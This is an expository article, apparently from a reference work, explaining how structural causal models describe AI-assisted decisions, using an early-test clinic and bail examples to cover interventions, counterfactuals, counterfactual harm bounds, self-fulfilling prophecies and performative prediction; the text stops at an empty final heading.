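# Structural causal models of AI-assisted human decisions

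## What a structural causal model is and how it describes an assisted decision

In AI-assisted decision making, a machine-learning system supplies a prediction and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a lender looks at an estimated risk of default before deciding whether to approve a loan. In the simplest version, the system is a classifier, a program trained on past cases to sort new ones into two classes. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the case belongs to the class of interest.

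A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how a process such as an assisted decision runs. It consists of assignments, each of which computes one quantity from its causes and random noise, together with the probability distribution of that noise. Econometricians of the 1940s already represented an action as a change to one equation in a system, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed this idea into a general theory of causation. SCMs suit assisted decisions because many questions about advice are causal. Records are enough to count how often a classifier is right, but whether a doctor decided better because of it also depends on what the doctor would have decided without it, which the records don't show.

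The running example is a doctor who must decide whether to order an early test for a disease. Testing a patient who has the disease is a good decision, and so is sparing a healthy patient the test. The doctor examines the patient and forms her own view, then looks at the classifier's number and decides.

### The pipeline as a list of assignments

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, wrote this process as an SCM. Some of its assignments produce the patient:

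X = f_X(E), V = f_V(E), Y = f_Y(E)

The others produce the decision and its value:

H = f_H(X, V, Q), B = f_B(X, H), T = π(H, B, W), U = u(T, Y)

The letters stand for the following.

- E is the noise that generates a case: everything that settles what the patient's features and disease status will be.
- X is the set of features the classifier sees, such as laboratory values in the record.
- V is the set of features only the doctor sees, such as how the patient moves and speaks.
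- Y is the label, 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.
- Q is whatever in the doctor herself affects her judgement, such as her training or how tired she is.
- H is her confidence that Y = 1 before she sees any advice.
- B is the classifier's confidence that Y = 1, as the screen displays it.
- W is whatever else sways the final decision once both confidences are known, for instance how many test slots remain that day.
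- T is the decision, 1 for testing and 0 for not testing, and the rule π that produces it is the decision policy.
- U is the utility, the value of decision T for a patient with label Y.

Each equation assigns the value on its right side to the variable on its left, as in a computer program. X, V and Q determine the doctor's confidence H, but forcing H to another value would not change them.

E, Q and W are the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The rest are endogenous, meaning the assignments compute them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines any SCM by four components: the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables, the functions, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. All the randomness comes from that distribution, so the values of E, Q and W determine the whole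 encounter between doctor and patient, including the utility.

Much of the content of such a model lies in which variables the assignments leave out. T does not appear in the assignment for Y, because ordering a test does not change whether the patient is ill. A treatment decision would need a different assignment. Y does not appear in the assignments for H and B, so the doctor and classifier have information about the disease only through the features. H appears in the assignment for B, which is unusual because most classifiers use only X. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez allow the extra input because one of their methods for adjusting the displayed confidence requires it.

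They also assume that E, Q and W are independent of one another, which could easily be false in a real clinic. If the doctor is more tired at night and sicker patients arrive at night, Q and E are correlated. In *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main causal frameworks, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) warn that authors use the name SCM both with and without the independence requirement, and that statisticians new to the field tend to underestimate how much this requirement assumes.

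Some versions of the pipeline drop W. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) keeps the early-test example but writes the policy as π(h, b), so two patients with the same pair of confidences always get the same decision. The paper studies how quickly a decision maker can learn the best policy from repeated cases, and it can leave out W because the best policy depends only on average utility. A model without W is not enough to answer questions about what a particular doctor would have done on a particular day.

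### Seeing, intervening, imagining

Following Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining.

Questions about seeing concern frequencies in the process as it ordinarily runs, such as what fraction of patients have the disease when the screen displays 0.8. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence value b it displays, a fraction b of the cases given that value have Y = 1. If the classifier is calibrated, 80% of the patients for whom the screen displays 0.8 have the disease. Because calibration describes only these frequencies, knowing that a classifier is calibrated is not enough to determine how its advice affects anyone's decisions.

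An intervention, written do(·), replaces one assignment with a fixed value and leaves the other assignments and the noise unchanged. For example, do(B = 0.8) replaces B = f_B(X, H) with B = 0.8 for every patient.

An invented clinic illustrates the difference. The doctor's confidence H and the classifier's confidence B that a patient has the disease are both 0.8 for half the patients, who look ill, and both 0.2 for the rest, who look well. The classifier is calibrated, so half of all patients have the disease. The doctor tests a patient whenever (H + B)/2 ≥ W, where W is uniform on [0,1], so her probability of testing is the average of the two confidences.

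| | Patients for whom the screen displays B = 0.8 | All patients, under do(B = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 80% | 50% |
| Share the doctor tests | 80% | 65% |

Displaying a high number does not affect whether a patient is ill, so the overall disease rate stays at 50% under the intervention. The testing rate rises from 50% to 65%. The doctor still tests 80% of patients who look ill, but she now tests 50% of those who look well, because the two confidences for those patients average 0.5. The 15-point rise is the effect of the advice. Estimating this effect from the frequency table alone would have given a larger number, because high values of B usually occur with high values of H.

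Seeing and doing can even rank the options in opposite orders. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. Recovery depends on both age and treatment, and in this model none of the oldest fifth recover on either treatment. With one choice of the model's free parameter, the recorded recovery rate is 0% for patients on the first treatment and 25% for those on the second. But if everybody were given the first treatment, 40% would recover, compared with only 20% if everybody were given the second.

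All of this relies on what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, the assumption that replacing one assignment leaves the others intact. They note that this assumption does not always hold in real systems. A doctor who notices that the screen displays 0.8 for every patient will soon stop looking at it, which changes π as well. Other researchers use influence diagrams for this problem.

Statisticians often express interventions in another notation, that of potential outcomes. Y(t) is the value Y would take under decision t. To get a potential outcome from an SCM, as Wang and colleagues explain, one puts the fixed value into the assignment and leaves the noise alone. The doctor's potential decision under displayed confidence b is therefore

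T(b) = π(H, b, W).

On any one occasion she has a potential decision T(b) for every b, but we observe only the one for the number actually on the screen, T = T(B). Where a decision can affect the outcome, the assignment for Y also takes the decision as an input, so Y(t) = f_Y(E, t). In the early-test model, Y(0) and Y(1) both equal Y.

The translation also works in the other direction, because one can treat the noise as a list of potential responses. If a doctor has H = 0.4 and the screen can display only 0.2 or 0.8, the averages are 0.3 and 0.6. She tests either way if W is at most 0.3, only on seeing 0.8 if W is between 0.3 and 0.6, and not at all if W is above 0.6. For this purpose, only which of these three cases W falls into matters, and their probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

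Imagining involves counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in a particular observed case had something been different. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines a counterfactual in SCM terms as the result of running the altered model under the same noise realisation that produced the observed case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez make a counterfactual claim about assisted decisions when they argue that a rational doctor who tested would also have tested had both confidences been higher, with everything else fixed. They call a policy that satisfies this claim monotone.

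### One counterfactual in three steps

Suppose the doctor had H = 0.4, the screen displayed B = 0.8, and she tested. Calculating whether she would have tested if the screen had displayed 0.2 takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: use what happened to narrow down the noise. The average of the two confidences was 0.6 and she tested, so W was at most 0.6. Before this observation W was uniform on [0,1]. Now it is uniform on [0, 0.6].
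2. Action: replace the assignment for B by B = 0.2. H stays at 0.4, because the doctor formed her own view before she saw the advice.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the narrowed noise. The average is now 0.3, so she tests if W ≤ 0.3. Given that W is uniform on [0, 0.6], this has probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

For a new patient, the doctor again has H = 0.4, and we set B = 0.2 by intervention. As before, she tests if W ≤ 0.3. We have no evidence yet about W for this patient, so it is still uniform on [0,1], and the probability that she tests is 0.3.

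Both calculations use the same altered model, but they differ in the evidence about W. Her testing the earlier patient suggests that the day favoured testing, perhaps because slots were free, and the counterfactual uses that evidence in the imagined case. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a game of chance in which one has to know whether the replay uses the same die roll or a new one.

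The two numbers are consistent. If the doctor had seen 0.8 and not tested, W would have been above 0.6, so she would certainly not have tested on seeing 0.2. With H = 0.4 and B = 0.8 she tests 60% of the time, so averaging over the occasions when she tests and those when she doesn't gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the interventional answer. If the policy did not depend on W, there would be no information about W to carry over from the observed decision, and the two numbers would be equal.

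Wang and colleagues borrow a more extreme case from a textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Intervening to make you guess tails instead would not change your expected winnings. But given that you guessed heads and lost, the counterfactual is that guessing tails would have won you $10,000. That doesn't make heads a foolish guess. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives a medical version, in which a drug is the best option on average but harms one patient in ten. A doctor who gives it has made the right decision on the information available, even if this patient would have done better without it.

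Data could not establish the figure of 0.5 without a further assumption. A second doctor might follow the same rule when the screen displays 0.5 or more but, on seeing a lower number, test if (H + B)/2 ≥ 1 − W. Since 1 − W is uniform on [0,1] just as W is, the two doctors test at identical rates for every combination of H and B, and no experiment that sets B and counts tests could tell them apart. Yet for the second doctor the counterfactual probability is 0, because she tested on seeing 0.8, so W ≤ 0.6, and on seeing 0.2 she would have needed W ≥ 0.7. Her policy is odd, and it is not monotone. Under monotonicity, every occasion on which a doctor would test at 0.2 is also one on which she would test at 0.8, and the answer of 0.5 then follows from the two testing rates alone.

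Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker pair of models. In both, half the patients recover with treatment and half recover without it, so a randomised trial finds no effect. In the first model, the treatment makes no difference to anybody, so a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. In the second, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, so the same patient would certainly have lived without it. They also prove that for almost every SCM, there is another that gives the same result for every possible experiment but a different answer to some counterfactual. They call this the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

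### What a perfect experiment leaves open

A quantity is identifiable if one can compute it from the available data under the stated assumptions. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, defines this precisely using the set of all values of the quantity that are compatible with the distribution of the data. If the set contains only one value, the quantity is identifiable. If several values remain but the data exclude others, it is partially identifiable, and one can only bound it. More data of the same kind do not help, because the definition already assumes that the distribution is known exactly.

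Suppose a trial decides at random, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the classifier's advice. Let Z = 1 if she does and Z = 0 if not. A decision is right if it matches the label, meaning that the doctor tests a patient who has the disease and does not test a healthy one. Doctors are right in 70% of cases alone and in 75% with advice. The average benefit of five percentage points is identifiable because it is the difference between the two arms. That difference alone does not determine how often the advice led a doctor to a wrong decision when she would have been right without it.

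In each case, the doctor would be right with or without the advice, wrong either way, right only with the advice (a rescued case), or right only without it (a spoiled case). The 70% of cases that doctors get right alone are those that are right either way plus the spoiled ones, while the 75% they get right with the advice are those that are right either way plus the rescued ones. Rescued cases therefore exceed spoiled cases by five percentage points, but the trial can't determine the exact share of either.

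The lower limit is 0%, since nothing prevents the advice from having rescued 5% of cases and spoiled none. For the upper limit, note that a spoiled case is by definition one that the doctor gets wrong with advice, and only 25% of cases are like that. The limit is attainable if every one of those errors is a case she would have got right alone. Both extremes reproduce the trial's results exactly:

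| | Fewest spoiled | Most spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 70% | 45% |
| Spoiled by the advice | 0% | 25% |
| Rescued by the advice | 5% | 30% |
| Wrong either way | 25% | 0% |

In the left-hand column, the advice helps slightly and does no harm. In the right-hand column, it changes whether the decision is right in more than half of all cases, and a quarter of patients get a wrong decision that would have been right without it. This is called counterfactual harm in the literature on assisted decisions.

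Kallus shows that, in general, the spoiled fraction lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁), where p₀ is the share of right decisions without advice and p₁ is the share with it. These bounds can't be tightened without further information, such as the patients' recorded features. With those features, one can calculate the bounds within each group of similar patients and average them. Suppose the trial's patients fall into two equal groups. In one, the doctor's accuracy drops from 90% alone to 80% with advice, and in the other it rises from 50% to 70%. The overall figures are still 70% and 75%, but the advice must have spoiled at least 10% of cases in the first group, and so at least 5% overall. The upper limit remains 25%. It would fall only if, in some group, doctors were right alone less often than they were wrong with advice.

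Finer groups can narrow the interval, but as *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out, extra covariates do not guarantee an exact value. Kallus's condition for an exact value is strict because it requires that, in practically every group, the decisions in one of the two arms be all correct or all incorrect.

The other way to narrow the interval is to add an assumption. If advice never spoils a right decision, for example, the answer is exactly 0%. A fall in accuracy within any group, like the drop from 90% to 80%, would refute this assumption, but the absence of such a fall would not prove it, because advice may correct at least as many decisions in a group as it spoils.

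Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, find the same asymmetry one level down, with an interventional question. A hospital has run a randomised trial of one diagnostic classifier, whose developers have since trained a better one. The question is how patients would fare with the new version. A new trial could answer it, but repeating the trial after every update is rarely feasible, and the old data only bound the answer. Even where the two versions make the same prediction, physicians may act on it more readily if the new one has a better record. The paper's SCM makes the outcome a function of the patient, the prediction and the classifier's track record, without modelling the physician's decision explicitly.

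To tighten the bounds, Zhang and colleagues assume that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than an incorrect one would have. They require this for every value of the noise, and hence for every individual. Data from a trial that included two classifiers would contradict this assumption if, among patients for whom one classifier was correct and the other wrong, average outcomes were better under the wrong one. Passing this test does little to confirm the assumption, as they acknowledge, because the test compares averages while the assumption is about individuals.

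## Features and outcomes: what each party sees and what the decision changes

The model draws a patient's features, X and V, and her disease status, Y, from a single source of noise, E. It does not make Y a function of X and V, even though doctors and classifiers infer the disease from the features, because assignments describe causes and a feature can be either a cause or an effect of the disease. For example, smoking may help cause the disease, while a raised marker in the blood may be one of its effects.

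Suppose E has three independent parts, E₁, E₂ and E₃, and the biology runs as follows:

smoking = E₁, Y = g(smoking, E₂), marker = k(Y, E₃)

Substituting each line into the next gives Y = g(E₁, E₂) and marker = k(g(E₁, E₂), E₃). The two features and the label are now functions of E alone, as in the model. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that their SCM therefore allows both causal features, which help produce the label, and anticausal features, which the label produces.

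An intervention that stops everybody smoking lowers the disease rate in the detailed version but appears to do nothing in the compact version, because replacing the assignment for X leaves Y = f_Y(E) unchanged. This is harmless as long as the questions concern advice and decisions, and nobody changes their features in response to the classifier. But people sometimes do, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan applicants who alter their payment patterns once a bank starts using a model. To describe them, f_X would need the bank's model as a further input.

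### What only the human sees

The private features V are one of the main reasons for leaving the decision to a person. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain set of laboratory values have the disease. A classifier that uses only X can do no better than display 0.5 for all of them, and no testing rule based on X alone is right more than half the time. Suppose also that half of these patients look unwell, and that 90% of those who look unwell have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. A doctor who tests only the patients who look unwell is then right in 90% of cases. This depends on her reading V well, which the model does not guarantee.

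*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person must deposit money (cash bail) to be released before trial. Their advice comes from the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores computed from criminal history and age. Judges also have a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes hear from the defence lawyer how long the person has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there.

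V can complicate later study of the records. If the doctor tests patients who look unwell, tested and untested patients with identical X still differ in V. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), sets out a causal framework for the labels in such records. In this framework, V is extra information that can make the human a useful complement to the classifier. When the decision affects the outcome, V is also a confounder, because it influences both the decision and the outcome. One remedy is to find a setting where researchers can see V too. In a later bail trial in Utah, judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) obtained those files for *Triage Score*.

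What the decision does to the outcome therefore matters a great deal, and there are four possibilities.

| Outcome | Arrows | Early-test example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the decision | E → Y | The patient has the disease today |
| Visible after only one decision | E → Y, T → record of Y | The same, but only the test reveals it |
| Changed by the decision | E → Y, T → Y | Advanced disease in five years, which early treatment can prevent |
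| Also changed by the prediction directly | E → Y, T → Y, B → Y | The same, but the patient hears her risk and stops smoking |

### Outcomes fixed before the decision

If Y is whether the patient has the disease today, Y(0) and Y(1) are equal, so one list of labels is enough to score any decision policy, including policies nobody has tried.

Laboratory experiments on AI advice mostly use outcomes that the decision doesn't affect. In one, people counted jellybeans with the help of an algorithm, and their answers didn't change the number of jellybeans. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experimental studies and found that 66 assumed that the decision does not affect the outcome, that the human has no private features, and that the label is exactly what the human cares about. None of the other six manipulated the effect of decisions on outcomes. Results from such experiments may not carry over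 to decisions about bail, loans or treatment.

The opposite mistake is to see an effect of the decision where there is none. In the invented clinic from the previous section, half the patients look ill, and 80% of them have the disease, compared with 20% of the rest. The doctor tests 80% of the patients who look ill and 20% of the others, so 68% of tested patients have the disease, compared with 32% of untested ones. Someone who assumed that the decision changes the outcome, and compared tested and untested patients directly, would wrongly conclude that testing causes the disease.

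### Outcomes visible after only one decision

Now suppose the disease is detected only if the doctor orders the test. Y is still fixed beforehand, but it is recorded only when T = 1. The graph therefore has an arrow from T to the record of Y, but no arrow from T to Y.

Treating such a record as complete gives wrong disease rates. In the same clinic, the true rate is 50%. An analyst who uses only the tested patients gets 68%, and one who counts every untested patient as healthy gets 34%. Comparing patients with the same X does not correct the rates if the doctor also uses V. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and randomising who sees the advice solves part of it.

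The gap in the record also affects how some authors define utility. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report an argument that if the label exists only when T = 1, the utility of T = 0 cannot depend on it, so u(0,0) = u(0,1). Their own conditions on the utility function allow for this by requiring only that u(0,0) ≥ u(0,1).

The argument is convincing for a loan, since a loan the bank never made cannot default. It is much weaker for the early test, because an untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, whether or not it is recorded. Suppose finding the disease is worth 1, testing a healthy patient is worth −0.2, and not testing is worth 0 in either case. If the probability of disease is p, testing is worthwhile when p − 0.2(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 1/6 (about 17%). If a missed disease instead counts as −1, the condition becomes p − 0.2(1 − p) ≥ −p, and the threshold drops to 1/11 (about 9%).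 Patients between the two thresholds go untested only because the utility function assigns no loss to a missed disease that the record doesn't show.

### Outcomes the decision changes

Let Y instead be whether the patient has advanced disease five years later. An early test can lead to early treatment, so Y(0) and Y(1) may now differ, and the record contains only one of them.

Suppose doctors have always tested a certain high-risk group, and 10% of the group develop advanced disease, whereas 40% would have without the test. A classifier trained on these records displays 0.1 for the group and is perfectly calibrated on past data. If a doctor assumes Y is fixed, reads 0.1 as a low risk and stops testing the group, the rate rises to 40%. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models trained this way underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from an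 intervention.

One way to simplify the problem is to use a single potential outcome as the label. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) do this with the Wisconsin trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* With T = 1 for cash bail, they judge a decision by Y(0), whether the person would offend or miss court if released without cash bail. Y(0) depends only on E, so it is fixed before the decision, but the record shows it only for people who did not get cash bail.

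The drawback is that this leaves out Y(1). *Triage Score* points out that a risk score that predicts only Y(0) cannot distinguish between defendants whom bail would stop from offending and those who would offend either way. The recorded outcome also depends on the decision. A person in jail cannot be rearrested for a new crime on the street, so an analyst who treats "no rearrest" as a fixed trait would conclude that the people judges worried about most were the safest.

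### How a prediction can fulfil itself and still look accurate

A prediction can bring about what it predicts when it guides a decision that changes the outcome. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct.

Some of these patients would have died even if life support had continued. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy transformative if it changes the outcome and operative if it changes only how the outcome came about. If T = 1 means continuing life support and Y = 1 means survival, then Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 in the transformative case, and both are 0 in the operative case. In both cases the record contains only Y(0) = 0, so doctors can't learn from it which of their predictions were mistakes.

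*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that monitoring a model's accuracy, even across many patients, may not reveal the harm. In its example, a hospital has always given radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. It wants to treat fewer people, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and keeps the therapy for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis and lose the therapy, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

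The measure of accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which in this example is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. It measures discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks patients. The following numbers are invented, with half the patients in each group.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
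|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

One patient in ten dies because of the new policy, yet the model's AUC rises. Withholding the therapy has widened the gap between the two groups, which makes patients easier to rank.

The formal result assumes one binary feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. The new policy treats a patient if the predicted probability of Y = 1 is above a threshold, and it treats one group but not the other. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group of patients fares worse. They then prove two things:

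- If the treatment does not lower the probability of Y = 1 in either group, and outcomes are uncertain in both, the model is self-fulfilling. This holds whether its AUC on past data was good or bad.
- If Y = 1 is the good outcome, the model harms a group exactly when the new policy takes away a treatment that helped that group or gives it one that hurts.

The radiotherapy policy meets both conditions. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared when treatment effects were moderate and when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

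A model's AUC can also fall when its use helps patients. Suppose nobody used to get the early test, and doctors start testing the half of patients at higher risk. In that half, the share who develop advanced disease falls from 30% to 15%, while it stays at 10% among the rest. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the groups have become more alike. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it, even though using it prevented disease.

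A calibration check, by contrast, would detect the change, because the radiotherapy model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% now survive. If nothing else at the hospital had changed, the direction of the error would also show that the policy did harm. However, researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. Write π_old(x) and π_new(x) for the old and new treatment decisions in the group with feature x. The change in that group's outcome is

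P_new(Y = 1 | x) − P_old(Y = 1 | x) = [π_new(x) − π_old(x)] × [P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)].

If a model is calibrated on both the old and the new data, the left side must be 0 in both groups. For each group, one of the factors on the right must then be 0, so either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on that group.

These theorems cover a deliberately simple setting and do not extend to past policies that varied between patients. The paper recommends testing whether a model helps by randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing patient outcomes.

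### Retraining and performative prediction

People usually retrain a model that has lost its calibration. In the radiotherapy example, retraining makes matters worse. The retrained model predicts 60% and 20%, so the hospital treats the same patients as before and the next batch of data looks the same. The model is now calibrated, its AUC is 0.71, and no comparison of its predictions with current outcomes would reveal the problem.

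Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt (2020) founded the general study of such loops, which they called performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarised the theory in *Performative Prediction*. The theory centres on the distribution map D(θ), the distribution of features and labels that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if, of all models, it has the lowest prediction error on the data that its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no model has a lower error when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

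The retrained radiotherapy model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data observed at a stable point never count against the model. Current data are enough to check whether a model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every other model.

The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a stable point. Let ε measure how far the data move when the parameters change, γ how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to changes in the data. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, at most 1/32 of the original distance remains after five rounds. A strict treatment threshold breaks the assumption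 that small parameter changes move the data only slightly, because a tiny change in a prediction near the threshold can change a whole group's treatment.

Even a performatively optimal model need not be good for patients, because the loss measures prediction error. A calibrated prediction p has an average squared error of p(1 − p). When everyone received radiotherapy, the error was 0.24 in both groups. After the change, it is 0.24 for slow-growing tumours and 0.16 for fast-growing ones, an average of 0.20. The error falls even though more patients die, because outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning".

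The field is still mostly theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has measured a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Most experiments use a fixed dataset and an invented reaction to the classifier. Real data are easier to use when predictions change the outcome but not the features, as in the early-test model.

More recently, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove bounds on how far one can generalise from the people a model has already affected, for example from an app's existing users to its future ones. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it.

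### Outcomes the prediction reaches by another route

So far the prediction has affected the outcome only through the decision. But suppose the doctor tells her patient that the screen displays 0.8, and the patient stops smoking in response. The assignment for Y then needs B as an input, Y = f_Y(E, T, B), and the notation Y(t) is no longer enough.

Ben-Michael and colleagues write Y(z, t) for the outcome when Z = z and T = t, and assume that Y(0, t) = Y(1, t). This means that showing the judge the score affects the outcome only through the decision. The assumption fails if the judge tells the defendant about the recommendation and the defendant changes their behavior in response. The trial guards against this by blinding defendants to whether the judge has the score.

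An analyst who overlooks the direct route from advice to outcome attributes its effect to the decision. Imagine a trial in which the doctor tests every patient, with or without advice. Advanced disease develops in 15% of patients tested without advice and 10% of those tested with it. If advice affected outcomes only through the decision to test, the two rates would differ only by chance. It would be wrong to conclude that advice improved the doctor's decisions, since the doctor made the same decision every time.

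Whether there is another route also depends on how much T records. Judges in Wisconsin could impose conditions such as monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If seeing the score made a judge order more monitoring, the score could affect the outcome even with T unchanged and the defendant blinded. A bank's risk prediction may also raise the interest rate on a loan, making default more likely. If T records only whether the bank approved the loan, the interest rate is a separate route.

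For some purposes, there is no need to separate a prediction's effect on the outcome through decisions from its direct effect. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses an SCM in which a single arrow from the prediction to the outcome covers both. The paper aims to estimate E[Y | X, do(B = b)], the average outcome for people with features X if they were given prediction b. This is enough to forecast how a new classifier would affect outcomes, but it can't show whether decisions improved.

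In general, this quantity is not identifiable when B is a fixed function of X, because the records then contain no two people with the same features but different predictions. Random noise in the predictions would solve this. Rounding can also help, because two patients with almost identical features may fall on either side of a rounding boundary and receive different predictions. The effects of the features and the prediction can also be separable if the classifier is a more complicated function of the features than the outcome is. All of this requires records of the predictions as well as the outcomes.

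### Labels that stand in for the outcome of interest

In all four versions, Y may not be the outcome the doctor cares about. Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the outcome of interest, which the data do not contain, and Y for the proxy label that the classifier learns to predict. For example, a health system may want to know who needs care but use the cost of past care as a proxy. Similarly, courts that want to know about reoffending have records of rearrest.

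The decision can affect the outcome of interest, Y*, and the recorded outcome, Y, differently. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve her health and increase her costs, so a successful programme would look like a failure in a model that uses cost to measure need. In the early-test example, Y* might be having the disease and Y a diagnosis in the hospital's records. Ordering a test makes a diagnosis more likely but doesn't make the disease more likely, so groups that doctors rarely test will look healthier than they are.

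Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias in labels. Measurement error, the gap between Y* and Y, can arise whether or not the decision affects the outcome. The other four are concerns only when it does:

- Intervention effects: past decisions changed the outcomes in the data.
- Selective labels: the data show an outcome only for some decisions.
- Selection bias: past decisions depended on people's features, so some groups are over- or under-represented.
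- Confounding: something unmeasured influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Selective labels belong on this list because the framework treats a label that appears only after one particular decision as dependent on the decision.

Ordinary testing on held-out data cannot detect measurement error, because those data also contain Y and not Y*. Researchers can instead check whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts others, or calculate how large the measurement error must be to overturn a conclusion. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which researchers imagine a classifier that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them about it.

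One worry about assisted decisions is that errors in the label will be counted as the human's errors. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease, but the records show a diagnosis for only 30 of them. A doctor who tests exactly the 40 ill patients agrees with the records in 90% of cases. A classifier that predicts the records perfectly agrees in 100%, but following it would leave 10 ill patients untested. Anyone scoring both against the records would advise the doctor to trust the classifier more. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no experiment on how to distinguish this kind of justified scepticism from mere dislike of algorithms.

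## The human's own judgement and the classifier's advice

A doctor can be justifiably sceptical of a classifier only if she has her own judgement to compare with its advice. In the model, her judgement is H = f_H(X, V, Q), her confidence that the patient has the disease. The advice is B = f_B(X, H), the classifier's confidence.

### The doctor's confidence

H is the doctor's own judgement, recorded before she sees the classifier's advice, because any number she gives afterwards already reflects that advice. Suppose she would have said 0.4 on her own, but she sees the classifier's estimate of 0.8 and then reports 0.6. An analyst who treats 0.6 as her own judgement will underestimate how far the advice moved her. Recording H first also prevents a loop in the model in which H and B depend on each other.

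Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez let H take only a few ordered values, such as low, medium and high. They cite behavioural studies which found that people's confidence comes in a few distinct levels. Using few levels also makes estimation more practical, because estimating how often patients have the disease when the doctor's confidence is medium and the screen displays about 0.7 requires many such cases. In their own data analysis, they use three levels for H and eight for B, and ignore any of the 24 combinations with fewer than 30 cases. With 100 levels for H, the same data would be split among 800 combinations.

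They call H monotone if the disease rate never falls as her confidence rises:

P(Y = 1 | H = h) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′) whenever h ≤ h′.

This condition is much weaker than calibration. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease when she reports 0.1, 40% when she reports 0.5, and 50% when she reports 0.9. All three numbers are wrong, but H is monotone because it puts the three groups in the right order. The condition concerns only averages over all patients with a given H, so the order can still be wrong among patients with the same laboratory values.

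Q captures differences between doctors, and between one doctor's good and bad days, which limits what we can infer from H. A high value of H may mean that the patient looks ill or that the doctor is easily alarmed.

The model assumes that Q and W are independent, but this may not hold if a cautious doctor both reports higher confidence and tests more readily at any given confidence. H would then carry information about W. The counterfactual calculation in the first section took W to be uniform for a doctor with H = 0.4, so it would need a different distribution.

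### Shaping confidence

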